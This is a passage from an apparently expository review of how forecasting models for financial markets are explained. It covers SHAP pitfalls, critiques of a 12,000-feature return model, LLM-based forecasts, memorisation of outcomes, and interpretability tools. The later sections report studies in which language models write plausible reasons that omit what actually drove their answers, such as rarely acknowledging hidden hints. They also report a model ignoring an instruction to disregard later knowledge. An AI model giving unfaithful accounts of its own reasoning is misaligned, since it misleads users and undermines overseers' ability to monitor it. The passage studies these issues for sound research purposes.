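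When two inputs are nearly identical, the split in importance between them may have little to do with the market. In the convolutional network that Valensky and Mohaghegh trained on the S&P 500, the closing price accounted for 29% of total permutation importance and the adjusted closing price, its near-duplicate, for 11%. The network's design may explain the difference. Its filters cover two neighbouring columns at a time, so six columns produce five filter positions. A pooling step then merges these positions in pairs and, under common software defaults, drops the fifth. The closing price would therefore reach the rest of the network through two positions, the adjusted closing price through one, and volume, in the last column, through none. Volume did score zero, but it also scored close to zero in the other models.

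The same arithmetic would drop the latest day if the network's input covered an even number of days. SHAP and LIME both showed that the network ignored that day. Valensky and Mohaghegh suggest that slightly older prices reveal the underlying patterns better, and they treat the two methods' agreement as a reason for confidence. If the latest day never reached the later layers, both methods were right about the network, but their agreement is not evidence about the index.

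### Companies that cannot exist

SHAP's usual way of filling in missing inputs can create impossible combinations. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal, and are +1 as often as −1. Half of the filled-in examples will then pair +1 with −1. No company in the training data has that combination, so training did not constrain the network's output for it.

Consider a fourth network, which computes x₁ + 2 × max(0, x₁ − x₂). The extra term is zero whenever the inputs agree, so its forecasts match those of the other three. For a company with +1 on both, the average forecasts are:

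- 0 with neither input known
- 3 with only x₁ known, the average of 1 and 5
- 0 with only x₂ known, the average of 1 and −1
- 1 with both known

The share of x₁ is the average of 3 and 1, which is 2, and the share of x₂ is the average of 0 and −2, which is −1. The bar chart would show x₂ lowering the forecast by one point, but x₂ has never lowered the forecast for any company in the data.

SHAP could instead fill in only values that fit the known ones, so if x₁ is +1, x₂ must be +1 too. All four networks would then get a 50/50 split, including the one that never uses x₂. In *The Anatomy of Machine Learning-Based Portfolio Performance*, Goulet Coulombe, Rapach and colleagues (2025) use terms from earlier work, calling an attribution "true to the model" if it fills in values regardless of the known inputs and "true to the data" if it respects the relationships between inputs. They prefer the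 first, partly because the second can credit an input that the model does not use. That seems right for anyone checking a model, but it makes the attribution depend on forecasts for companies that could not exist.

Permutation importance can also test a model on unrealistic data. For example, shuffling the S&P 500's daily high on its own creates days when the high is below the low. A validator can at least count how many of the artificial cases resemble real ones, and trust the attribution less when few do.

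### Unstable explanations and methods that disagree

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list instability among the limits of post hoc explanations, since a small change in the inputs can produce a drastically different explanation. They cite a 2018 finding that methods such as LIME, which alter the inputs and measure how the output changes, are more prone to this than gradient-based methods. An analyst can easily test for instability by repeating the explanation with slightly different inputs, and then with networks trained from different random starting weights. If the attribution changes while the network stays the same, the explanation method is probably fragile or the forecast is very sensitive to small changes in that company's inputs. If it changes only between networks with similar forecasts, the data probably allow several ways of reaching the same forecast.

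In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists and compared common explanation methods on tabular, text and image data. The methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most, and practitioners had no principled way to choose between them. The study included credit data but no market forecasts.

In a newer study of US shares, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues measured how much groups of inputs contributed to a portfolio's performance, once with Shapley values and once by breaking the link between one group and the forecasts while leaving the other groups alone. The two methods often gave substantially different results.

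Joint effects are one likely reason. In the earlier example, removing momentum alone lowers the forecast by 0.9, and removing low volatility alone lowers it by 0.7. These drops add up to 1.6, but the forecast is only 1.2 above its baseline. The total is too high because each removal takes away the whole joint effect, which Shapley's rule would split between the two inputs.

Saliency methods can also mislead on time series. They score every input at every time step, usually from gradients, to show which moments a network relied on. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020), Ismail and colleagues tested common saliency methods on artificial series in which they knew which inputs mattered and when. The methods often failed to find those inputs. Price data may be harder still, because yesterday's index level is almost the same as today's, so a network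 can rely on either, much as it can with two suppliers' figures. Using returns instead of price levels removes much of this overlap, since one day's return is a poor predictor of the next.

There is no known correct explanation against which to check explanations of a real market model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that there is no universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete, and that a misleading explanation can look plausible. Researchers can plant a pattern in artificial data and test whether an explanation method or a model finds it, but real data may contain other patterns.

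### What moved the forecast and what made it accurate

An ordinary attribution can show that an input raised the forecast, but not whether that made the forecast more accurate. *The Anatomy of Out-of-Sample Forecasting Accuracy* (Borup, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues, 2022) introduces the performance-based Shapley value to measure the effect on accuracy. It uses Shapley's rule to divide the model's error on new data, rather than its forecast, among the inputs.

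Suppose a model forecasts a return as a + b, where each input is +1 or −1, equally often and independently of the other. Returns in fact follow a alone, and the model picked up b by chance. Both inputs move every forecast by 1, so an ordinary attribution ranks them equally. The average squared errors tell them apart:

| Inputs the forecast uses | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| None (the forecast is 0) | 1 |
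| a only | 0 |
| b only | 2 |
| Both | 1 |

Adding a lowers the error by 1 and adding b raises it by 1, whichever is added first. The performance-based values are therefore −1 for a and +1 for b, and the model as a whole is no better than a forecast of zero.

Real returns are very noisy, and the noise adds about the same amount to all four errors. It cancels out in a very long sample but not in a few years of data. At an R² of 0.4%, the improvement to be divided among 161 inputs is only 0.4% of the squared variation in returns, so any single input's share will probably be very imprecise.

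Borup and colleagues applied the measure to forecasts of US inflation. They also proposed a "model accordance score", which compares how inputs rank by influence on predictions in the training data with how they rank by contribution to accuracy on new data. The two rankings differed in important ways for individual inputs. Returns are harder to predict than inflation, so the differences could well be larger in market models, but the inflation results cannot establish that.

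Goulet Coulombe and colleagues extend the idea to portfolio performance. Their program reveals groups of inputs in random order. At each step it forecasts the return of every share, sorts the shares, forms the portfolio and calculates its performance over the whole test period. A group's contribution is the average change in performance when the program reveals that group. The contributions add up to the difference in performance between the model's portfolio and a baseline, here the market.

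When a fund buys the top-ranked group of shares and sells the bottom-ranked group, its position in a share depends on how that share's forecast ranks against the others. If the Treasury-bill rate raises every company's forecast by half a percentage point, it gets a visible bar in every SHAP chart but doesn't change the ranking, so it has no effect on what the fund buys or sells.

The test used XGBoost models, not neural networks, with 207 company characteristics in 20 groups. The model was retrained every month, and performance was measured from 1973 to 2021. The portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 1.80, compared with 0.47 for the market. The risk, earnings, momentum and seasonal momentum (the tendency of some shares to do well in the same month each year) groups accounted for 0.86 of the 1.33 difference. The sales and ownership groups made performance worse.

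The contributions also changed over time. Risk and momentum usually helped until 2002 but often hurt afterwards, while earnings, investment and seasonal momentum helped consistently. A ranking of which inputs move the forecasts could miss this change, because the model may keep using momentum as heavily as before. Still, a firm that drops momentum after seeing this result needs later returns to test whether dropping it helped, because it has already used the existing test data to make the decision.

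### A model with 12,000 features and 12 observations

An explanation has also changed how researchers judge a well-known forecasting model. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Malamud, Kelly and Zhou (2024) argued that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are. They proved that models with more parameters than observations can do better, and reported that such models did so when forecasting the US market's return.

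In *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, Nagel (2025) examined their most striking version, which starts with 15 inputs, including the market's dividend-price ratio and last month's return. A program multiplies the inputs by random weights, adds them up, and takes the sine and cosine of the result. It repeats this until it has 12,000 new variables, called random features. A linear regression trained on only the previous 12 months then uses these features to forecast next month's return. The larger the forecast, the more the strategy invests in the market.

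The model resembles a neural network with a single hidden layer whose first set of weights is random and never trained. It is therefore not a deep network, but researchers use such models to study large networks because the mathematics is easier.

Many sets of 12,000 coefficients fit 12 returns exactly, and the "ridgeless" version of the regression picks the set with the smallest coefficients. Nagel shows that its forecast is always a weighted sum of the 12 returns in the training data:

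r̂ₜ₊₁ = w₁rₜ + w₂rₜ₋₁ + … + w₁₂rₜ₋₁₁

The weight on each past return depends on how closely the inputs before that return resemble the inputs now. With thousands of random features, the similarity between two months approaches exp(−2d²), where d is the distance between their inputs. The similarity is 0.61 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.14 at a distance of 1. The actual model rescales its features, which changes the formula slightly.

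Most of the inputs change slowly, so the latest months resemble the present most and their returns generally get the largest weights. Trading on the forecast is therefore a momentum strategy, which buys after the market has risen. When the inputs are volatile, months differ more from one another and the weights shrink, so the strategy takes smaller positions. Nagel calls the combination volatility-timed momentum. With decades of training data, the same method could learn from what followed similar months long ago, but here it has only the latest 12 months.

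A SHAP chart would probably not have revealed the momentum strategy. It would divide each forecast among the 15 inputs, perhaps giving a large bar to the dividend-price ratio. Past returns affect the forecast through the fitted coefficients, which SHAP holds fixed. Dividing the forecast among the training returns instead reveals the strategy.

Nagel then built a much simpler rule. It gives the latest monthly return a weight of 12/78, the one before it 11/78, and so on down to 1/78, and divides the total by the average variance of the inputs. He compared the two strategies by their information ratios, which measure the return that exposure to the market does not explain, relative to its volatility:

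| Data | 12,000-feature model | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Actual returns and inputs | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Returns altered so that they tend to reverse | −0.19 | −0.43 |
| Inputs with the signs of their monthly surprises flipped at random | 0.23 | 0.39 |

In the actual data, accounting for the simple rule removed about two thirds of the model's unexplained return and left the rest with a t-statistic of 0.9. When the returns were altered so that gains tended to reverse, a model that learned from its training data should have stopped buying after gains. This one kept buying and lost money, although the loss, with a t-statistic of −1.8, was just short of the usual threshold for significance. Flipping the signs hardly reduced performance, even though it destroys much of the information in the inputs. It keeps their persistence and changing volatility, however, and a non-linear model might still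 learn something from volatility, so this test leaves some doubt.

Malamud and colleagues observed that the strategy reduced its investment before recessions, and interpreted this as something the model had learned. Nagel argues instead that the inputs tend to become more volatile around those times, which automatically shrinks the weights. Both explanations fit the chart of positions, but Nagel's tests favour his.

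He also calculated the best performance such a model could achieve. If returns depended on all 12,000 variables and contained no noise, twelve observations would give an annual Sharpe ratio of only about 0.10, because they cover so few of the directions in which the variables can move. With realistic noise, the ratio would be 0.017. The reported ratio was about 0.30, far higher than the model could have achieved by learning in this setting.

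Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that the challenges have "little bearing" on the original theory or findings. They discuss how complex models learn from small samples and distinguish a model's nominal complexity from its effective complexity. In a placebo test, they replaced the inputs with equally persistent artificial ones, and the model lost its advantage, which suggests that the real inputs matter. Nagel objects that the artificial inputs had constant volatility, so the test also removed the volatility timing that he considers essential. His own test with flipped signs keeps that timing, so it is a fairer test of his explanation.

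Kelly and Malamud also answer criticism from another researcher, who found that performance stops rising with complexity if one averages the forecasts from different random draws before measuring performance. They respond that an average of many simple models is itself a complex model. This is reasonable, but it does not affect Nagel's result, because with 12,000 features the random draws barely change the weights on past returns.

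Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, propose an even simpler description, that the strategy closely resembles one based on the average return over the past 12 months. They centred the features and added an intercept, which the original model lacked. At the penalty on large coefficients that Malamud and colleagues preferred, the two strategies' returns had a correlation of 0.96 to 0.98. Once they accounted for the 12-month average, neither the large model nor Nagel's rule had a significant advantage.

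When the program selected the penalty from the training data, it selected the largest one available in 48% of months. That penalty reduces the forecast almost exactly to the 12-month average. Despite its 12,000 features, the model typically had only about 2.5 effective degrees of freedom, so it was about as flexible as a regression with two or three coefficients.

The 12-month average helped to time the market from 1931 to 1974 but not from 1975 to 2020. In the later period, the large model had a Sharpe ratio of 0.35 at the preferred penalty, compared with 0.56 for holding the market. When Guo and colleagues matched returns with inputs from randomly chosen periods, about two thirds of the trials produced a higher Sharpe ratio than the real inputs. Part of this evidence concerns their modified model, but they argue that the original model also owes its success to the 12-month average, which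 enters through features that the model does not centre.

The critics have the stronger evidence on the narrow question of whether the model learned to time the market from 12 months of data. They have not shown that large models are useless, and Nagel does not claim that they are. He points to a related model of individual shares that performs better when trained on 360 months of data than on 12, as one would expect if it were learning, whereas the market-timing model performs better with 12 months than with longer windows.

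Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, shows that a random-feature model can beat a forecast of zero only if the penalty on its coefficients is large enough. The penalty must be larger when the signal is weaker, and larger still when the relationship between inputs and returns changes. Portfolios built with this guidance did better than a short-term reversal strategy, so a large model may still be useful when its penalty suits the data.

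This doesn't change the original backtest, but it gives a validator more important questions to ask than whether 12,000 features are too many: whether the fund wants a momentum position, why the gains faded after the 1970s, and how much the fund could lose if the market reverses.

### A description of the model or a cause of returns

In *Causal Factor Investing* (2023), Marcos López de Prado, a researcher and investment manager, objects more broadly that the industry's researchers usually explain returns by choosing the variables that best fit past data, without stating what causes what. If they leave out a common cause, or control for something they should not, the estimated effect can be wrong or even have the wrong sign. More data will not fix this, and the strategy may fail when conditions change.

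Suppose investors' appetite for risk drives both the money flowing into a share and its later return. A one-point rise in appetite raises flows by one point and the expected return by 0.5. A model trained only on flows will learn to forecast 0.5 × flows, and an attribution will correctly attribute the whole forecast to flows. Then an index provider adds the share to an index, which forces funds to buy it. Flows rise by one point and the forecast rises by 0.5, but in this example appetite and the expected return do not change. The attribution still describes the model correctly, but an analyst who read it as showing what causes returns would have bought the share for no good reason.

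The usual reply is that a validator needs a description of the model. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues choose attributions that are true to the model for this reason, and they cite research that supports the choice with causal arguments. Changing an input and running the network again shows what causes the forecast, but no experiment on the network can show what causes the return.

The reply is convincing about validation. In the example, the attribution shows that the forecast depends entirely on flows. A validator can then ask what happens when flows rise for some other reason, but only one who knows about index changes will think to ask. López de Prado's objection still applies to anyone who shows a client the same bar chart as the reason a share will rise.

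## Forecasts from language models and the reasons they write

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by computing a probability for every possible next token. An analyst can get a market forecast by giving the model a headline or company filing and asking whether the news is positive, negative or neutral for the share. A program then takes the most probable label, or turns the probabilities into a score, and ranks the shares. *The Price of Thought* (2026) describes the same sequence for models that reason at length before they answer. Their reasoning leads to stock scores, which lead to holdings and then to returns after trading costs.

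Unlike the networks in the earlier sections, a language model can write a reason for its forecast. The reason is usually fluent and specific, and it looks like the explanation analysts and clients have been asking for.

### A reason is more output

A separate program computes an attribution by changing the inputs or following the gradients to measure how the inputs affect the forecast. A language model generates its written reason by the same next-token process as its forecast, and nothing in that process checks whether the reason matches how the model computed the forecast.

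If the model gives its forecast before its reason, the reason cannot have influenced the forecast. If it writes its reasoning first, a method researchers call chain of thought, the reasoning can influence the forecast because later tokens depend on earlier ones. But the forecast also depends directly on the headline and on whatever the model learned in training, and the written reasoning may mention neither.

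Suppose a model reads the headline "Profit rises 12%, but company cuts its outlook" and answers "negative", writing that the outlook matters more than past profit. An analyst cannot tell from this reason alone whether the answer depended on the cut, but can find out by deleting the second half of the headline and asking again. If the answer is still "negative", the cut was not needed, and the company's name may have been enough.

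*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a plausible rationale shows only that a model can write rationales. A rationale can still be useful for summarising a pattern or suggesting a hypothesis, but its facts need checking. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) reports that models asked to do an equity analyst's work wrote coherent, persuasive narratives that contained recurring errors, including inconsistent data, misread financial figures and wrong arithmetic.

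### How many articles it takes to flip a forecast

*Can News Predict the Market?* (Karaoglu and Gowda, 2026) presents a forecasting system on which the deletion test is easy to run. The system collects news about a company and uses RoBERTa, a small language model that classifies text, to score how well each article supports the labels "bullish", "bearish" and "neutral". It then averages the scores, giving more weight to articles that are recent, that many outlets carried, or that report the kind of event that usually moves prices within the forecast period. The forecast is neutral unless the bullish or bearish score passes a threshold.

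One study covered 480 forecasts for 20 US companies, over periods of 1 to 31 days starting between April 2025 and January 2026. Always answering "neutral" would have been right on 48.4% of the 192 forecasts kept for testing. All five language models tested did worse, and the most accurate, FinGPT, was right on 38.0%. FinGPT could recognise bad news, correctly classifying the tone of 98.7% of individual financial sentences on which all the human annotators agreed, but bad news is a poor guide to how the price will move next.

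Falls were especially hard to forecast. RoBERTa correctly forecast 9 of the 38 falls, but its reported scores imply that it forecast about 70 in total. Its forecasts of a fall were therefore right about 13% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from picking cases at random.

Karaoglu and Gowda tested how much each forecast depended on particular articles by removing the articles that supported it, starting with the most influential, until the forecast changed. The median number removed was 10, out of an average of about 131 articles per case. In 20 cases (10.4%), removing one article was enough. This method does not always find the smallest set, so fewer removals may be enough to change some forecasts. When a forecast depends on a single article, an analyst can use the result straight away by reading that article.

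They also rated the evidence behind each forecast using warning signs such as a small flip set or a narrow gap between the top two labels. High-rated forecasts were right 49.4% of the time, compared with 28.9% for medium and 26.3% for low. The difference is clear, but the high-rated forecasts beat "always neutral" by only about one case. The ratings may partly separate neutral forecasts from the rest, since the reported scores imply that RoBERTa's neutral forecasts were right 53% of the time and its others 24%.

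A different language model, Llama, then wrote a summary of the evidence for each forecast. Although most of the forecasts were wrong, an automatic check found no unsupported statements in the summaries over 150 runs on 30 cases, and repeated summaries of the same case were very similar.

### Language models that narrate attributions

A language model can also put another model's SHAP values into words. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions*, tested how accurately it does so. They used XGBoost, not a neural network, to predict monthly US share returns from 30 characteristics based on prices and trading, with a test period from 2012 to 2023.

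The narrator was Qwen3, an open-weight language model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. In every condition it received the forecast, its SHAP values and each input's current share of the model's total SHAP importance. Kim and colleagues then added more evidence step by step. Along with its prose, Qwen3 had to list each factual claim in a fixed format and cite the evidence for it. A program counted a claim as faithful if Qwen3 had been given the cited evidence and the claim matched it. The largest version of Qwen3 scored as follows:

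| Evidence given to Qwen3 | Faithful claims | Changes over time correct | Relations between inputs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast and current SHAP figures | 91.0% | – | – |
| + six months of raw importance figures | 69.6% | 34.0% | 52.5% |
| + calculated changes and trends | 90.3% | 99.0% | 57.3% |
| + a list of which inputs overtook which | 99.6% | 93.1% | 100% |
| + similar past periods | 98.9% | 90.0% | 100% |

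When Qwen3 was given only the raw figures, it had to work out the trends itself and often got them wrong. When ordinary code did the arithmetic and comparisons first, almost every claim the model made was faithful. It is therefore better to let code do the calculations and use the language model only for the wording.

The program checked the listed claims but not the prose, so Kim and colleagues asked another language model, Claude Opus 5, to judge 400 narratives from each of the last two conditions. It could tell from the text alone which way an input's importance had moved in 399 of the 400. The narratives were accurate but read more like lists than explanations, and the model gave them only about 2 out of 5 for combining the evidence into an interpretation.

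Ten non-experts interested in investing preferred the narratives that mentioned similar past periods, rating them 3.62 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.16 for those without. Yet those periods predicted the next month's average return only slightly better than periods chosen at random, with typical errors of 4.00 and 4.04 percentage points respectively. The sample is tiny, but the results are a reason to separate how useful an explanation feels from whether it improves decisions, which a later section discusses.

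In this study, a narrative is faithful if it matches the SHAP values, so it inherits their problems with overlapping inputs, which here include a share's closing price, highest ask and lowest bid for the month.

### Whether stated reasoning matches what drove the answer

When a language model makes the forecast itself, there are no SHAP values to check the reasons it writes against. Researchers have to change the question or interrupt the reasoning and see how the answer changes. Most of their tests use mathematics or general questions, and none of the tests described below uses market forecasts.

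In November 2026, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, proposed a measure that covers every step of the reasoning. They first work out which earlier steps each new step logically needs. They then measure how much information the model takes from those steps (D₂) and how much it takes from other earlier steps (D₁). The unfaithful share is

D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

On mathematics and multi-step questions, answers with more unfaithful reasoning were more uncertain. Unfaithful reasoning was only weakly or inconsistently linked to wrong answers, so a model's good record of correct answers is not evidence that its stated reasons are the real ones.

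Reading a model's reasoning closely does not reliably show which steps affected its answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) stopped small Qwen3 models after each step of a mathematics solution and let them finish it 50 times, to see how each step changed the chance of reaching the original answer. In one solution, two almost identical steps suggested there might be an earlier mistake, but only one changed the chance, raising it from about 52% to 94%. Language models that judged the text could only partly identify the important steps. When the smallest model reasoned at length, 61% of its responses were more likely than not to end correctly from the first step onwards, compared with 24% when it did not. Much of the later reasoning in those responses may have been unnecessary.

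The closest evidence from finance concerns investment advice. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, gave four GPT models 1,000 invented client profiles and asked for a portfolio and a rationale for each. They fitted simpler models to the recommendations to find out which client details predicted them. Ross and Lo made details such as age and income almost uncorrelated across the profiles, to avoid having to divide importance between overlapping inputs. For most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, and income accounted for very little. GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, spread the weight more evenly. A rationale that discusses a client's age, income and debts can therefore accompany a portfolio that depends mostly on stated risk tolerance.

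The most favourable result comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. The observers were five other language models, which predicted the answers with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

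(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the score is 9/30, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions on health, business and ethics, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. Written reasons therefore contain some information about how the model decides. But 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction.

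Researchers got a more pessimistic result from an earlier test, in which they hid a hint to the answer in the question. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on such a hint less than 20% of the time. The two results are compatible because an explanation can be informative on average and still omit the influence an analyst most needs to know about, which in a market forecast could be the company's name.

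A firm cannot look up how faithful a model's reasoning is. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and Anthropic and OpenAI test and report faithfulness in different ways.

### When the model has already seen the outcome

Language models learn from text written up to a cut-off date. If an analyst tests a model on news from before that date, its training text may have included what happened next. The model can then recall the outcome and write a sensible reason for it, using only facts that investors knew at the time.

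In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) show that GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, could recall the exact level of the S&P 500 on some dates and unemployment rates to a tenth of a percentage point. They also asked it whether US economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%, and told it to ignore everything after 2010. The model was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for later ones, so the instruction made no difference. For quarters after its actual training cut-off, it was right 40% of the time, though only a handful of such quarters existed when they ran the test.

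Hiding the company's name also often fails to prevent recall. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, numbers, places and dates from an earnings call by the furniture company Ethan Allen, and GPT-4o still identified the company, the quarter and the year. It also identified every anonymised call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Other researchers have found that anonymised headlines produce better forecasts than the originals, possibly because a model's general knowledge of a company interferes with its forecasts more than recall improves them.

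More back-testing cannot separate a model's forecasting skill from its memory of what happened. A researcher wants to know what the model would have answered if its training had ended before the event, but can only test a model whose training continued past it. A correct forecast could come from either skill or recall. A wrong one also proves little, because the model may be imitating someone who did not know the outcome. Memory of later events can also affect tasks that don't look like forecasts. A model that has read about the 2008 crisis may classify a 2007 article about housing as negative when a reader at the time would have called it optimistic.

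Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, offer a test for this. They give the model a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, with no news at all, and ask whether the share went up or down that day or whether the model does not recall. Their measure of recall is

L = P(up) + P(down)

On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs, and the next day its share price rose by as much as 318%. The model Llama-3.3-70B, given only the name, ticker and date, assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up".

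Gao and colleagues then check whether forecasts made from headlines work better where recall is stronger, with the regression

return = a + bF + cL + d(F × L) + error

where F is the forecast. A positive d suggests that memory is helping. In their data, a one-step improvement in the forecast, such as from neutral to positive, went with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. A one-standard-deviation rise in L added 0.067 points to that effect, or about a third. For forecasts of companies' capital spending, it added about 12%.

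The effect disappeared for dates after the model's cut-off in December 2023, which Gao and colleagues read as confirmation. But L also falls almost to zero after the cut-off, which leaves the regression little variation to work with and weakens this evidence. The fall in L is better evidence that the measure detects memory. Still, a low L does not rule out memory in a forecast, because a different prompt may bring out knowledge that the first one missed, as Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out.

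The safest remedy is to test a model only on events after its cut-off. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does this in real time by asking models for economic figures before their official release. Karaoglu and Gowda also used models that were mostly older than the news in their test, which may be one reason their results look so much worse than many back-tests. The disadvantage is that it takes a long time to collect enough returns to show skill, and the wait starts again with each new model.

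Another remedy is to train models only on text from before a given date. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) mentions one such effort, DatedGPT, and Gao and colleagues describe a 4-billion-parameter model that Kelly, Malamud and others trained on a trillion tokens in date order. These models allow long back-tests without this kind of leak, but they are expensive to train and much smaller than the leading commercial models. A good result for one of them does not carry over to the model a firm uses.

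### Reading the model's internal activity

Since a model's own account of its reasons is unreliable, some researchers look inside the network instead. At each layer, a language model represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number often responds to several unrelated ideas, so researchers train a second, simpler network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate them. It turns the activations x into a much longer list h, of which only a few entries are active at a time, and then rebuilds x from h:

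h = ReLU(Wx + b), x′ = Vh

Here W, b and V are constants learned in training, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises ‖x − x′‖² + α Σ|hᵢ|, which favours a list that preserves the information in x with few non-zero entries. Each entry is called a feature and ideally responds to one recognisable idea, such as credit risk.

Hariom Tatsat and Ariye Shater, quantitative analysts at Barclays, applied this to financial text in *Beyond the Black Box: Interpretability of LLMs in Finance* (2025). They believed theirs was the first such work in finance, although *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models* (2024) had already considered applications to financial services. For most experiments they used Gemma-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, with a list of 16,384 features.

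In one experiment, Tatsat and Shater recorded which features became active when Gemma read financial headlines, and trained a decision tree on those features to predict whether the share price would rise or fall. Bochman (2026), in notes on a talk Tatsat gave in April, reports that the data covered about ten years of headlines and that the team extracted around 200 features. The most important ones responded to financial terms, ticker symbols and place names. Tatsat and Shater publish the tree but give no accuracy figure in their text, so it is hard to tell whether it predicts anything. The importance of ticker symbols is a warning sign, because the tree may have learned which companies did well in those years. The tree is also a new forecasting model, so reading it explains its own forecasts rather than those Gemma would have given.

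In their other main experiment, they intervened in the model, which gives stronger evidence about what drives an answer. They asked Gemma to rate statements about companies on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive, and compared the ratings with human ones. They then artificially raised the activity of a feature related to credit risk and repeated the test. The number of "very positive" statements that Gemma rated correctly rose from 654 to 953. This shows that the feature can change the rating. Raising an unrelated feature by the same amount would help to show whether the ratings changed because of the first feature's connection with credit risk.

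Feature names need the same caution as written reasons. A language model usually writes the names, either by summarising the passages that activate a feature most or by describing a word while the feature is artificially raised. A name such as "credit risk" is therefore a hypothesis about what the feature responds to, and someone has to test it on new text.

The method does not yet look ready for routine use. It needs access to a model's activations, which suppliers of closed commercial models do not normally give. Tatsat and Shater add that manual analysis is not feasible for models the size of GPT-4 or larger, that automated tools are at an early stage, and that finance has no benchmark with known correct answers. In 2025 they described the approach as "not yet widely adopted". Bochman's 2026 notes say that the tools may inspect only a few layers and that setting alarm thresholds takes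 judgement.

Researchers continue to develop monitors based on a model's internal activity. In October 2026, Tatsat and Shater discussed their monitoring method on a Risk.net podcast, *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026). The same month, Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, presented a program that translates a model's internal activity into words at each token to detect where its written reasoning becomes unfaithful. A bank relying on such a monitor would have to set its own standard for it, since US guidance on model risk excludes generative AI.

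## Whether explanations improve analysts' judgement

An explanation can describe a network's calculation exactly without helping analysts decide better which forecasts to follow. To test whether explanations help, researchers compare the decisions of people given a forecast and an explanation with those of people given only the forecast. People's results can improve without their judgement improving, so the comparison has to be interpreted carefully.

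### Judgement and deference

Suppose a model calls the direction of 100 market moves and gets 55 right. An analyst reviews each call and either accepts it or takes the opposite side. If the analyst accepts a proportion a of the right calls and a proportion b of the wrong ones, the number of correct decisions is

55a + 45(1 − b)

| Right calls accepted | Wrong calls accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
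| 70% | 70% | 52 |
| 90% | 90% | 54 |
| 100% | 100% | 55 |
| 80% | 78% | 54 |
| 80% | 60% | 62 |

In the top three rows, the analyst can't tell right calls from wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 52% to 55% only because the analyst defers more, and it can't go past 55%. The last row shows discernment, which means accepting correct calls more often than wrong ones. The row with 80% and 78% shows that a little discernment is not enough. To beat the model, an analyst has to reject a larger number of wrong calls than right ones, which gets harder as the model improves.

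If explanations raise accuracy from 52% to 54% in an experiment, the gain may therefore come from deference alone. Deference adds more when the model is more accurate. If the model is right 75% of the time, every ten points of extra deference add five correct decisions per hundred, compared with one in the example above. Because results also vary by chance, it takes more than 200 independent calls to reliably detect even the gap between 62% and 55%.

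Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people make better decisions with an AI in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). Participants judged the tone of product reviews and answered law-school admission test questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase that gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Accepting a wrong answer from the AI is called over-reliance.

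*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer et al., 2022) reviewed many such experiments and also found that people did better with an explained AI than with no AI, but no better than with the AI's predictions alone. Most of these experiments used tasks with a known answer, such as classifying a text. Forecasting markets is harder for both the person and the model.

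### Trading with explanations

*Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations* (Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations on 184 people from an online panel. About half had never traded shares and the rest had little experience. Each made four decisions, two on whether to buy $100 of a share and two on whether to sell. They saw a price chart, some technical indicators, a model's prediction of whether the price would be higher in a week, and the model's confidence. They earned £5, plus £0.50 for each correct decision. The model was a random forest, not a deep network, and was right about 71% of the time on test data.

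Each participant made one decision without an explanation and one with each of these:

- a table of the three most similar days in the past
- a table of the inputs, shaded by their Shapley values
- a rule made of thresholds, showing how much less precise it would be without each one

Cau and colleagues chose 32 cases so that the model was right in exactly half of them, both when its confidence was high (75% to 90%) and when it was low (12% to 55%). Someone who accepts right and wrong calls at the same rate scores 50%, whatever that rate is, so the scores measure only how well people tell right calls from wrong ones. The design also made the displayed confidence misleading, because a call with 85% confidence was as likely to be wrong as right.

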